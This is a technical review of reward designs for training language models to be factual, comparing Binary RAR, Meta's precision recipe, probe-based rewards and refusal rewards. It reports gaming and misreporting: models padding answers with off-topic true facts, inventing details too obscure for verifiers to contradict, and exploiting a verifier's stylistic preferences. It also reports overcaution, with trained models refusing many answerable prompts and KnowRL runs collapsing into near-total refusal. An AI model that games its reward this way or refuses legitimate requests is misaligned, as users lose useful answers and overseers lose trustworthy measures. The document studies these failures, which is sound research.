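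Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested coverage rewards outside factual questions as well. They had language models write a list of key points for each prompt. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points earn the remaining 0.2 only once the answer covers every required one. Call this coverage score C. Let G be 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise, and let J again be a win against the base model's answer. These are their results for Qwen3-4B:

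| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Win rate in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.8% |
| G | 41.2% | 0.334 | 10.8% |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 J | 30.8% | 0.418 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 G + 0.5 C | 25.8% | 0.480 | 18.0% |
| 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 J | 27.3% | 0.499 | 29.2% |
| C | 9.7% | 0.546 | 37.6% |

Factuality training did not directly include creative writing, yet the creative writing win rate halved when the reward was G alone and nearly doubled when it was C alone. The sum of G, C and J was the only reward that beat the base model in all three columns. It also did so on a second model, an 8B Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

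The reward with the logarithm, adapted from Meta's, lowered the Llama model's coverage from 0.364 to 0.223 and halved its creative-writing win rate. This is not a fair test of Meta's original recipe, because Wang and colleagues replaced the gradual precision term with the all-or-nothing G and set λ to 0.1, the value at which Meta's own win rate fell below 50%. G adds a full point and a win adds only 0.1, so a win cannot make up for a single unsupported sentence.

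### Multiplying the scores

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire multiply the reward terms. Their reward relies on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro first labeled claims as supported or unsupported using web search, and the probes learned to predict such labels at a small fraction of the cost.

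The model they trained was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. When the probes flag a claim in one of its answers as a likely hallucination, the model writes a short comment in a separate context, in which it maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. The comment earns

R = legibility × substance × probe score

The base model evaluates whether the comment is readable and specific about what was wrong. Another probe estimates how likely the comment is to resolve the error.

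In practice, a comment must pass both judgments to receive the probe's score, which is kept within set limits. A vague comment gets 0 regardless of the probe's prediction, and an illegible one gets −0.2, so the reward is not a strict product. Both judgments assess the comment on one claim, and no part of the reward measures whether the original answer helped the user.

The paper's headline is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. It has three parts:

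- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers.
- 35 points come from inserting the comments into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the text more accurate.
- 13 points come from comments that correct or retract a false claim.

The figure also depends on best-of-32 sampling. For every flagged claim, the model writes 32 comments, a majority vote decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the probe selects the best comment of that type. When the comments are not inserted into the text, the reduction is 31%. The untrained model achieves a similar reduction when it has the probes and inserts its own comments. Only the 10% reduction measures how training changed the model's normal answers. In the same relative terms, Meta's recipe cut the share of unsupported claims by 42%, from 55.0% to 31.9%,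 though with a different model and verifier.

Prasad and colleagues also ran ten standard benchmarks. Nine scores, including those for math and reasoning, changed by one point or less. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The set-up may also have missed some losses, because the base model scored much lower in it than Google reports (23.3% against 83.8% on the math benchmark MATH).

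In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, effectively a tie. Those answers contained no inserted comments, so the evidence of unchanged quality applies to the model with the 10% reduction. The 58% reduction came from a different set-up. When comments were inserted, the text occasionally degenerated after repeated or severe corrections.

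### What happens when one term dominates

An answer's factuality a and quality q, both between 0 and 1, can be combined into one reward by adding them (a + w × q, where w is the weight on quality) or multiplying them (a × q). In the sum, raising factuality by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the reward, even if the answer is useless. In the product, it adds 0.1 × q, so accuracy adds little to the reward for a poor answer. For example, an answer made of filler might have a = 0.95 and q = 0.2, while a useful but less accurate one has a = 0.70 and q = 0.8. With w = 0.1, the filler gets the higher reward from the sum (0.97 versus 0.78) but the lower reward from the product (0.19 versus 0.56).

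A sum of rewards fails when the model can gain more from one term than it loses on the others. The model may neglect helpfulness, as in KLCF's truthfulness-only run, or accuracy, as when Wang and colleagues rewarded only coverage. A small penalty may not prevent this. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if every claim was supported and subtracted at most 0.2 if it gave little information. A bare but correct answer therefore scores 0.8, while a rich answer with one unsupported claim scores 0 at best. The penalty can only affect the ranking of two answers if both are fully supported or both are not, and the number of claims per answer still fell on all the team's long-form tests.

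Products have the opposite weakness. If every answer in a group fails the same gate, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if the answers differ in other ways. Qwen3-4B wrote fully supported answers 21.4% of the time before training. If the chance were the same for every prompt, 38% of groups of four would contain no such answer (0.786 to the fourth power). The true share would be higher, because some prompts are much harder than others. In those groups, a sum would still teach the model something about coverage, but not about accuracy. A gate also makes the judge's errors more harmful, because one mistaken "illegible" verdict reduces the reward for a good correction to zero.

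Weights also work differently in a product, where multiplying q by a constant scales every reward equally and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. To make quality count for more, a developer must raise q to a power or move the threshold of a gate.

Wang and colleagues conclude from their rubric experiments that multiplicative gates suppress coverage and that soft sums work better. But their main results do not include a product of G and C, so the published numbers mostly show the harm from using the all-or-nothing G alone. Prasad and colleagues do not compare their product with a sum in their main experiments. The choice between the two forms is still based more on reasoning than on a controlled test.

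### How GRPO changes the balance

The weights in the formula do not fully determine how much each reward counts, because the original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this division can erase the difference between meeting one goal and meeting two. Suppose two answers can each earn 1 point for each of two goals. If one answer earns 0 and the other 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer meets both goals and earns 2, the advantages are the same. *BalCapRL* (2026), which concerns image captions, proves a related limitation. GRPO cannot distinguish two answers with the same weighted total, even if one is accurate but dull and the other makes up for factual errors with a lively style.

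Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each reward separately within the group, then adding the results. This gives the answer that meets both goals an advantage of 1.41 before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

A weight of 0.1 would have a different effect under this method. In the example above, Meta's version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and the judge's verdict was enough to put answer A ahead of B. If we normalize precision and the verdict separately and then give the verdict a weight of 0.1, A scores −0.35 and B +0.06, so B stays ahead. With equal weights, A scores +0.43, just below C at +0.45. Copying μ = 0.1 from one training set-up to another could therefore make the relevance term much weaker. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also objects that separate normalization still weights the rewards implicitly and that conflicting rewards can still interfere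 with each other.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as it does in KLCF, conflict between rewards can also enlarge the advantages. If accurate answers tend to be less helpful, the two scores partly cancel out and the totals in a group differ less. Dividing by this smaller spread enlarges the remaining differences. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that, for the same difference in total reward, negatively correlated rewards produce larger advantages and positively correlated rewards produce smaller ones.

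Changing the weights may do little if one goal is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve math problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5B model learned the length limit within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. On a 7B model, halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult math competition. Granting the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalization, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

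A factuality reward could work the same way, for instance by counting precision only when the judge rates the answer at least as good as the base model's. The filler answer about immigration law would then earn nothing for its many correct facts. Liu and colleagues tested only tool use, math and code, where programs can check the results, and a relevance judge makes more mistakes than those programs.

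## Rewarding only answers in which no error is found

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for relevance, detail or style, so Tong Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the answers useful. They reason that if every error-free answer receives the same reward, training should not change which of those answers the model is more likely to produce.

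### From web pages to a verdict

The team gathers the evidence before training starts. GPT-4.1 picks out WildChat requests that call for checkable facts, and a Google search collects up to ten web pages for each one. Prompts with fewer than three reliable pages drop out. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The current model writes eight answers to each of 16 prompts.
2. For each answer, a keyword-matching method called BM25 selects eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the cached pages.
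3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the passages and the whole answer in a single pass and looks for contradictions, such as a wrong date or name.
4. The answer gets 1 if there are none and 0 if there is at least one.
5. GRPO updates the model, and the KL penalty pulls it back toward the base model.

The verifier's instructions state that "omitting information is not a factual error". The verifier also accepts statements that the passages neither confirm nor contradict. The four versions of the Eiffel Tower answer in the opening section illustrate the effects of these rules, assuming the passages mention when the tower lost its height record.

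| Version of the answer | Precision | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| As written, with one false claim | 0.75 | 0 |
| Without the false claim | 1.00 | 1 |
| First sentence only | 1.00 | 1 |
| As written, plus three true facts about the Paris metro | 0.86 | 0 |

The metro facts raise precision because they dilute the error, but they can't rescue an answer under Binary RAR. More generally, suppose an answer has n claims and the verifier passes each independently, with probabilities p_1 to p_n. The expected reward is then

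p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Adding a claim multiplies the expected reward by a number no greater than 1, so it never raises that reward. Under Meta's precision term, a new claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of passing exceeds the current reward. Binary RAR removes this incentive to pad an answer but strengthens the incentive to leave things out. For example, cutting a claim with a 60% chance of passing raises the expected reward by two-thirds.

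A padded answer can still outscore a more informative one. In the invented Leon Wildes example, the answer full of immigration law contained no false claims, so it would earn 1, while the most informative answer would earn 0 if the passages contradicted any of its claims. The brief, accurate answer would also earn 1, whereas Meta's precision term would score it below the padded one.

The all-or-nothing rule is workable only because the verifier checks for contradictions rather than support. Among the claims that Song and colleagues labeled by hand, search results contradicted under 3% and supported 55%. At those rates, again treating claims as independent, an answer with 23 claims would have none contradicted about half the time, but all 23 supported only about once in a million answers. A rule that required support would therefore almost never give the model a reward to learn from. The drawback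 of checking only for contradictions is that a model can invent details without penalty if they are too obscure for the cached pages to contradict.

### Why other behavior should survive

As the opening section explained, the ideal solution under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its base-model probability times exp(r / β), where r is the reward. For two error-free answers, y and y′, the factor is the same and cancels:

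P(y) / P(y′) = [P_base(y) × exp(1/β)] / [P_base(y′) × exp(1/β)] = P_base(y) / P_base(y′)

The version of the paper that Tong Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 includes the result that training makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the relative probabilities of error-free answers. If the base model is twice as likely to write one error-free answer as another, so is the ideal trained model, because changing that ratio would increase the KL penalty without increasing the reward.

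The share of error-free answers rises from s in the base model to

s × exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s × exp(1/β))

If s = 10% and β = 0.5, then exp(1/β) is 7.39 and the new share is 0.739 / (0.9 + 0.739), or 45%. Here is the same calculation for a prompt with four possible answers, using invented probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Ideal solution, β = 0.5 | Ideal solution, β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
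| Detailed, no error | 1 | 5% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Brief, no error | 1 | 4% | 18.0% | 40% |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Detailed, with errors | 0 | 90% | 54.9% | 0% |

The first three answers stay in the ratio 5 : 4 : 1 throughout. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the distribution in the last column the filtered model, because we can produce it by sampling from the base model and discarding every answer that fails the check. It is the closest to the base model in KL divergence of all distributions that give only answers that pass the check.

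The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the formula above does not describe it exactly. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the ideal solution for that version, leaving out clipping. It still multiplies the base probability by a factor that, for a given prompt, depends only on whether the reward is 0 or 1, so answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. But the share of successes rises much faster. Starting from 10% with β = 0.5, one round of ideal updates would bring it to about 99%, compared with 45% without the division.

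Plain precision partly shares this property, since every fully supported answer scores 1 and the ratios between such answers would also stay fixed. The main difference is that binary RAR gives 0 to every answer with an error, whereas precision gives a higher score to an answer that surrounds its errors with safe claims. When most of a model's answers contain at least one error, as is likely with long biographies of little-known people, a model trained with a precision reward learns mostly from comparisons between flawed answers.

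### Shorter answers without breaking the theorem

The theorem guarantees that the mix of error-free answers stays the same, but that mix can differ a lot from the mix of all answers. In the four-answer example, detailed answers make up 95% of the base model's output but only 50% of the filtered model's, even though the ratios among the error-free answers are unchanged.

Length is the clearest case, because each additional claim is another chance to make a mistake. If every claim has a 95% chance of being right, 60% of 10-claim answers contain no error (0.95 to the tenth power), compared with 21% of 30-claim answers. Suppose that half of a base model's answers have 10 claims and the other half have 30. Filtering then has the following effect:

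| Accuracy per claim | 10-claim answers without error | 30-claim answers without error | Average claims before | Average claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 20 | 15.3 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 20 | 10.2 |

Answers shorten most on subjects the model knows least about. This may be what users want, since most long answers on such subjects contain an error. But answers can still become shorter and less detailed even if training preserves the distribution of error-free answers. On biographies, Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's average number of claims by more than half, while the number of correct claims hardly changed.

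Correct claims that the verifier wrongly flags add to the pressure toward shorter answers. If it flags 1% of true claims, about 10% of flawless 10-claim answers and 26% of flawless 30-claim answers receive a reward of 0. Missed errors reduce this pressure, because the eight passages hold about 4,000 tokens at most, and a long answer on several topics may contain errors that none of them addresses.

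The theorem also applies to one prompt at a time, and only to prompts in the training set. It guarantees nothing about math or code, where Binary RAR applies neither the reward nor the KL penalty. Math and code scores changed little, which Tong Chen and colleagues attribute to the small overlap between those areas and the factual training prompts.

### How far the trained model is from the ideal

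By Dymetman's formulas, a model that starts with 10% valid outputs needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90%. At 0.001, the value used for Qwen3-8B, the factor exp(1/β) has 435 digits. The ideal solution would then have practically no detectable errors, even on a prompt where the base model succeeds once in a million attempts.

Many errors remain after training. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B still answered 26.8% of questions incorrectly, although it could have avoided all of these errors by answering "I don't know". In long answers, 37.5% of claims still lacked support. This second figure is weaker evidence because the evaluation counts unsupported claims, while the reward penalizes only contradicted ones and may never have penalized some of the claims that remain.

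One reason for the gap is that training can only reinforce answers the model writes. If 10% of its answers to a prompt are error-free, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no error-free answer (0.9 to the eighth power), and the reward gives no signal for those groups. If only 1% are error-free, 92% of groups give no signal. Training also lasted only about 2,000 steps.

Another reason is that a neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so making one answer more likely also makes similar ones more likely. Mroueh's derivation instead assumes a model that can represent any distribution. If only one answer in a group of eight has no detected errors and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If that answer is also the shortest, the update may teach the model to be brief in general, which the formula for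 the ideal solution does not capture.

Dymetman uses a toy model to show how badly this can go when β is small. The model writes sequences of three symbols, each chosen from a set of three, and earns a reward of 1 if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify, but the model sees only the previous symbol when it writes the next one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and with β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one. Other parameter settings came much closer to the filtered model but had lower validity, which outweighs everything else when β is small. Dymetman presents this collapse as a likely tendency in larger models but does not prove it.

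A short, vague answer is the easiest valid output for a chatbot to learn. This fits the KL test mentioned earlier, in which the model gave such answers and its AlpacaEval score fell at β = 0.001 but not at 0.003.

The theorem's ideal solution cannot explain this result, because it is practically identical to the filtered model at either penalty value. Models trained perfectly at the two values would therefore have behaved alike. The benchmarked models stopped training before reaching that solution, so the penalty must have worked by changing the path of training, for example by slowing the drift toward short answers.

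Models did give vaguer or shorter answers when the penalty was too weak, so the ICML paper's lay summary goes beyond this evidence when it states that models can't cheat in this way.

It is also unclear which model the test used, because its description names none. The penalty value that failed, 0.001, is the one listed for the main run on Qwen3-8B, in which AlpacaEval held steady. The most likely explanation is that the team used Qwen3-4B, whose main run has the successful value of 0.003. If so, a penalty strong enough for one model is too weak for a smaller one from the same family, and developers would need to tune it for every new model. If the test did use Qwen3-8B, its result is hard to reconcile with that of the main run.

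### Results on Qwen3

The long-form tests are biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether evidence supported each claim, and GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval responses. The table also includes a run rewarded only by a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10.

| Model and reward | Biography, hallucination rate | WildHallucinations, hallucination rate | Average | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
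|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% | 18.7% |
| Quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 14.9% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 81.9% | 50.5% | 66.2% | 41.7% | 12.6% |
| Quality rating | 82.6% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 42.3% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 61.1% | 32.6% | 46.9% | 38.4% | 11.7% |
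| Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 43.0% | 12.5% |

Binary RAR lowered the average hallucination rate by 24.4 points on the 8B model and by 28.5 points on the 4B model, or about 40% in relative terms. AlpacaEval scores changed by −0.8 and +1.3 points, respectively. With 805 prompts, chance alone could produce changes of that size, so the results are consistent with no loss of helpfulness or with a loss of a point or two.

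Without the correction for length, the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate also barely changed, from 59.4% before training to 59.3% after. Its answers had become shorter, which usually lowers the win rate, so the remaining text was presumably at least as good as before.

In one published example, about US states named after royalty, the base model makes false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trained model omits those statements and adds correct examples, so it sometimes does more than remove false claims.

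On the 8B model, Binary RAR and VeriScore had almost the same results on WildHallucinations and differed by 5.9 points on biographies. Their main difference was in chat quality. On the 4B model the pattern was reversed, with a larger gap on biographies (14.6 points) than on AlpacaEval (4.6 points).

Training with the quality rating as the reward made both models hallucinate more often and hardly raised their AlpacaEval scores. In a test on a single answer, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1. A judge's rating therefore can't replace fact-checking, although this run did not test the two together.

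Checkpoint selection may account for part of the stability. The team's rule was to stop training once the score on any of its ten general benchmarks had dropped by more than 10%, and it reported results on the same benchmarks. This rule makes large losses unlikely in the published models. Still, Binary RAR's relative losses on the chat benchmarks were at most about 4%, well within the limit.

### Variants that did not work

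To find out which part of the design matters, Tong Chen and colleagues tried three alternatives.

| Reward | What the verifier checks | What lowers the score | Possible scores | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | Whole answer | A contradiction | 0 or 1 | Chat quality preserved if the KL penalty is strong enough |
| Thresholded VeriScore | Single claims | Missing support | 1 if precision reaches 0.5, else 0 | Still sensitive to style, with lower utility |
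| Conflict-only VeriScore | Single claims | A contradiction | Percentage of claims not contradicted | Correct but less relevant statements, lower AlpacaEval score |
| Rating | Whole answer | Doubt about accuracy | 0 to 10 | Model exploits the verifier's taste in style |

A binary score based on a threshold can still be raised by padding. An answer with four supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.40 and scores 0. Adding three true but off-topic facts raises its precision to 7 out of 13, or 0.54, and it scores 1 even though all its errors remain. The conflict-only score has a similar weakness. If the passages contradict one of an answer's ten claims, it scores 0.90, and adding ten filler claims that they don't contradict raises that to 0.95. Binary RAR would give both answers 0, with or without the filler.

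The rating variant uses the same verifier model as Binary RAR and also gives it the whole answer, but has it rate its confidence that the answer contains no error. Two flawless answers might get 8 and 10 because one sounds more assured, and GRPO would then reinforce that tone. A yes-or-no verdict removes most of these small differences in score, but training would still reinforce a style that makes the verifier miss errors.

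None of these tests extracts individual claims and gives a reward of 1 only if no claim is contradicted, so they don't show whether judging the answer as a whole has any benefit besides speed. The reward G from *From Refuse to Richness* is fairly close, since it is also all-or-nothing and checks each sentence. But it rejects unsupported sentences as well as contradicted ones, and it halved Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing. The lenient treatment of claims without evidence may therefore matter as much as the binary score, though this is only a conjecture because the two studies used different prompts and benchmarks.

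### Was the comparison with VeriScore fair?

Tong Chen and colleagues conclude that continuous rewards such as VeriScore are prone to reward hacking and that Binary RAR resists it. They trained with each reward using the same base model, training prompts and 32B verifier model. The evaluation used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims as the VeriScore reward, which should have favored VeriScore, but Binary RAR still had the lower hallucination rate.

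In other respects the baseline was weaker than the methods it represents. It had no relevance term, and the appendix includes instructions for extracting and verifying claims but none for judging relevance. Adding a relevance judge to the precision term of Meta's reward, which is also continuous, raised the win rate by 10.9 points. The AlpacaEval gap between VeriScore and Binary RAR on Qwen3-8B is 11.7 points, so a relevance term might have closed much of it, though the models and prompts differ too much to be sure.

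The baseline also had less evidence than standard VeriScore, which runs a separate web search for every claim. It checked each claim against four passages of up to 256 tokens from pages cached for the prompt. Its reward counts a true but specific detail as an error if those pages do not mention it, while Binary RAR does not. This favors vague statements more than a full search would, and may have pushed the baseline toward the superficial text that the team observed.

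At the published checkpoint, the VeriScore-trained 8B model's losses on both chat benchmarks far exceeded the stopping rule's 10% limit. An earlier checkpoint would probably have kept more of its chat quality but hallucinated more. The KL test covered only Binary RAR, so a stronger KL penalty might have helped VeriScore too. Testing both rewards at several checkpoints and penalties would show whether Binary RAR reduces helpfulness less for the same gain in accuracy.

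The comparison shows that Binary RAR preserves chat quality better than a reward for precision alone on two Qwen3 models. The ICML abstract mentions tests on "multiple widely used models" but gives figures only for Qwen3-8B. It is still unknown whether Binary RAR also beats a precision reward with a relevance term. The reruns by Amatya and colleagues cannot answer this because they include Meta's recipe but not Binary RAR.

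## Changes in length, detail and willingness to answer

A model can raise its precision by adding true claims, dropping false ones or declining to answer. Telling these apart requires counting the words, total claims and supported claims in each answer. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign, one of the offline methods from 2024, its answers shrank from 705 to 593 words on average, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, so the average answer went from about 54 claims to about 59. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, which made the answers less accurate. Xilun Chen and colleagues measure detail by supported claims alone, because a model can also lengthen an answer by inventing facts.

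### Claim counts under the two main methods

Meta's factual reasoning recipe and Binary RAR both make answers more precise, but they change the claim counts differently.

| Method and test | Total claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reasoning recipe, six prompt sets | 45.6 → 39.8 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 |
| Binary RAR on Qwen3-8B, biographies | 30.0 → 13.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |

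Meta's recipe produces answers with more supported claims and half as many unsupported ones, while the total number of claims falls only slightly. About 27% of the claims still lack support. The gain in detail is uneven. Supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, which accounts for about two-fifths of the total gain, but barely changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) and FAVA (30.7 to 30.8). Factory-Hard was the only set on which the judge preferred the base model's answers more often than not, so some of the added facts may be filler. The reported 23% overall increase in supported claims uses a base-model average of 23.5, but the six scores average 24.1, which makes the increase about 20%.

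Both the reasoning and the answers lengthened sharply early in online training and then leveled off. Training started from the supervised model, which made only 17.5 supported claims per answer, so part of the growth restored detail that the supervised stage had removed. The reasoning also makes users wait longer, because the model must write it before they see an answer. In the rerun by Amatya and colleagues, which had about a tenth of the training steps, supported claims fell slightly, from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on AlpacaFact. The increase in detail may therefore depend on much longer training.

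Almost all of the claims that Binary RAR removed were wrong. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained, instead of 8.6. Tong Chen and colleagues conclude that the model leaves out claims it is unsure of. (The error rates calculated from the table's averages are lower than the published hallucination rates of 76.2% and 45.8%, probably because the published rates weight every answer equally, regardless of length.) A reader gets a much shorter text with five errors instead of 21, but only about as many correct facts as before. These are averages, so the number of correct facts may have fallen for some people and risen for others.

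On biographies alone, Meta's recipe raised supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8, while Binary RAR left them unchanged. This is consistent with how the two rewards work, since F / (T + 1) can reward an additional true claim and Binary RAR never does. However, the two teams used different base models and different tools for extracting claims, so the size of the gap means little.

### When true claims disappear too

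Answers can also lose correct claims, as they did when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with two versions of an all-or-nothing reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. One version checked only the final answer, and the other checked a summary that the model wrote of its reasoning. The number of correct claims per answer is the claim count multiplied by the share of claims that are correct.

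| Qwen3-4B | Biographies, total claims | Biographies, correct claims | LongFact, total claims | LongFact, correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.6 | 4.8 | 22.6 | 20.3 |
| Final answer checked | 5.2 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning summary checked | 8.0 | 6.1 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On LongFact, where 90% of the claims were already correct, the better of the two versions removed about two wrong claims and six correct ones per answer. This is a poor trade for most readers. The lack of a KL penalty and the rule of counting unsupported claims against the answer may both have contributed.

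Refusals explain part of the decline on biographies. The team checked responses by hand and found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography prompts. The team's measure of fully correct answers counts refusals as correct, so refusals probably account for most of the reported rise from 5% to 44%.

These runs included the small penalty for uninformative answers described earlier. Wang and colleagues also tried two alternatives. In one, a judge compared the new answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one, ignoring accuracy. This hardly increased the number of claims. The team suspects that the judge still preferred the shorter new answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer and, unlike Meta's detail bonus, counted false claims as well as true ones. It made answers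 longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests.

### Letting the user choose the strictness

All these methods fix the balance between accuracy and detail during training. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set it with each request, and uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. A user might ask for a biography containing only information the model is 90% confident in.

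To create training examples, the team had Mistral-7B write a biography, which GPT-4 split into single facts. Mistral then estimated how likely each fact was to be true. The team removed the least certain facts one by one until the remaining facts reached the target accuracy, and GPT-4 joined these back into a text. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced about 3,300 examples. The table shows the share of test biographies that met the requested level.

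| Model | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with instruction | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained model, with instruction | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone did not help, but the trained model became more accurate as the user asked for more accuracy. Its control over accuracy is still weak, because even at the target it meets most often, more than three-quarters of its answers miss. An answer with no errors also meets the 80% target, so a user who wants 80% accuracy would do better to request 100%.

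Gong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of facts per answer. At about 90% accuracy, the trained model gives more facts than the original model with the same instruction, though the two curves are close together. Their count includes both correct and wrong facts, so it measures total claims, not detail level. The test covers only biographies and one model. It shows that a user can have some control over the trade-off, but not that this approach balances the two better than reinforcement learning.

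### How the reward determines when to decline

The simplest way to avoid a false statement is to decline, and the reward determines when this pays. Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong one w and a refusal d, and the model has probability p of being right. Answering has the higher expected reward if

p × c + (1 − p) × w > d

which means

p > (d − w) / (c − w)

The method for short questions in *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores more on average than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or two-thirds. At a 60% chance, answering scores 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for refusing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses +1, 0 and −1 instead, and compares this with a reward that treats refusals as errors.

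| Reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, tested by Wei and colleagues | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Short questions in Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | +2 | +1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% (never pays) |

In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with an accuracy-only reward and once with a three-level reward, then tested it on four question-answering benchmarks, supplying retrieved documents with each question. With the accuracy-only reward, the model answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% wrongly, and almost never declined. With the three-level reward, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 36.8%. It still answered more questions correctly than before training, when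 it got 37.7% right.

Meta's recipe gives a model little reason to decline, because a refusal with no claims scores 0 on the precision term and gets at most 0.1 from the judge. A refusal that adds correct background facts, as in the answer about Leon Wildes, can score almost 1. In the short rerun by Amatya and colleagues, refusals on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, fell from 81.2% to 41.4%. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, and wrong answers rose from 15.4% to 53.4%. But on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, refusals rose from 10.8% to 36.8%. Both changes were already present after the supervised stage, so the factuality reward did not cause them.

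### How KnowRL collapsed into refusals

KnowRL also checks the facts in the model's reasoning. According to Amatya and colleagues, a wrong answer can then earn partial credit, f, between 0 and 1. This changes the threshold for answering to (2 − f) / (3 − f), which is 60% for f = 0.5 and still 50% when every fact in the reasoning is correct (f = 1). The fact check weakens the incentive to decline but does not remove it.

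GRPO can amplify this incentive. If seven of eight answers to a question are wrong and the eighth is a refusal, the average reward is −0.75. The refusal has an advantage of +1.75, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes refusing more likely, and nothing in it limits this to questions the model can't answer. Once all eight answers are refusals, every advantage is zero, so training has no obvious way to make the model answer again.

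Amatya and colleagues saw this in four of their five KnowRL runs. The runs differ in whether they include the "cold start" (a supervised stage before reinforcement learning) and whether they use the paper's settings or those in the released code, which has a learning rate ten times higher.

| Run | Refusals, first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Final fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
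| No cold start, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Same, with a bug in the fact check repaired | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No cold start, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Cold start, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

The successful run avoided collapse, but it probably did not learn when to decline. At a refusal rate of 0.2%, fewer than 2% of groups of eight answers would contain a refusal, so there would rarely be one for the reward to reinforce. In the last run in the table, the cold start did not prevent collapse at the higher learning rate.

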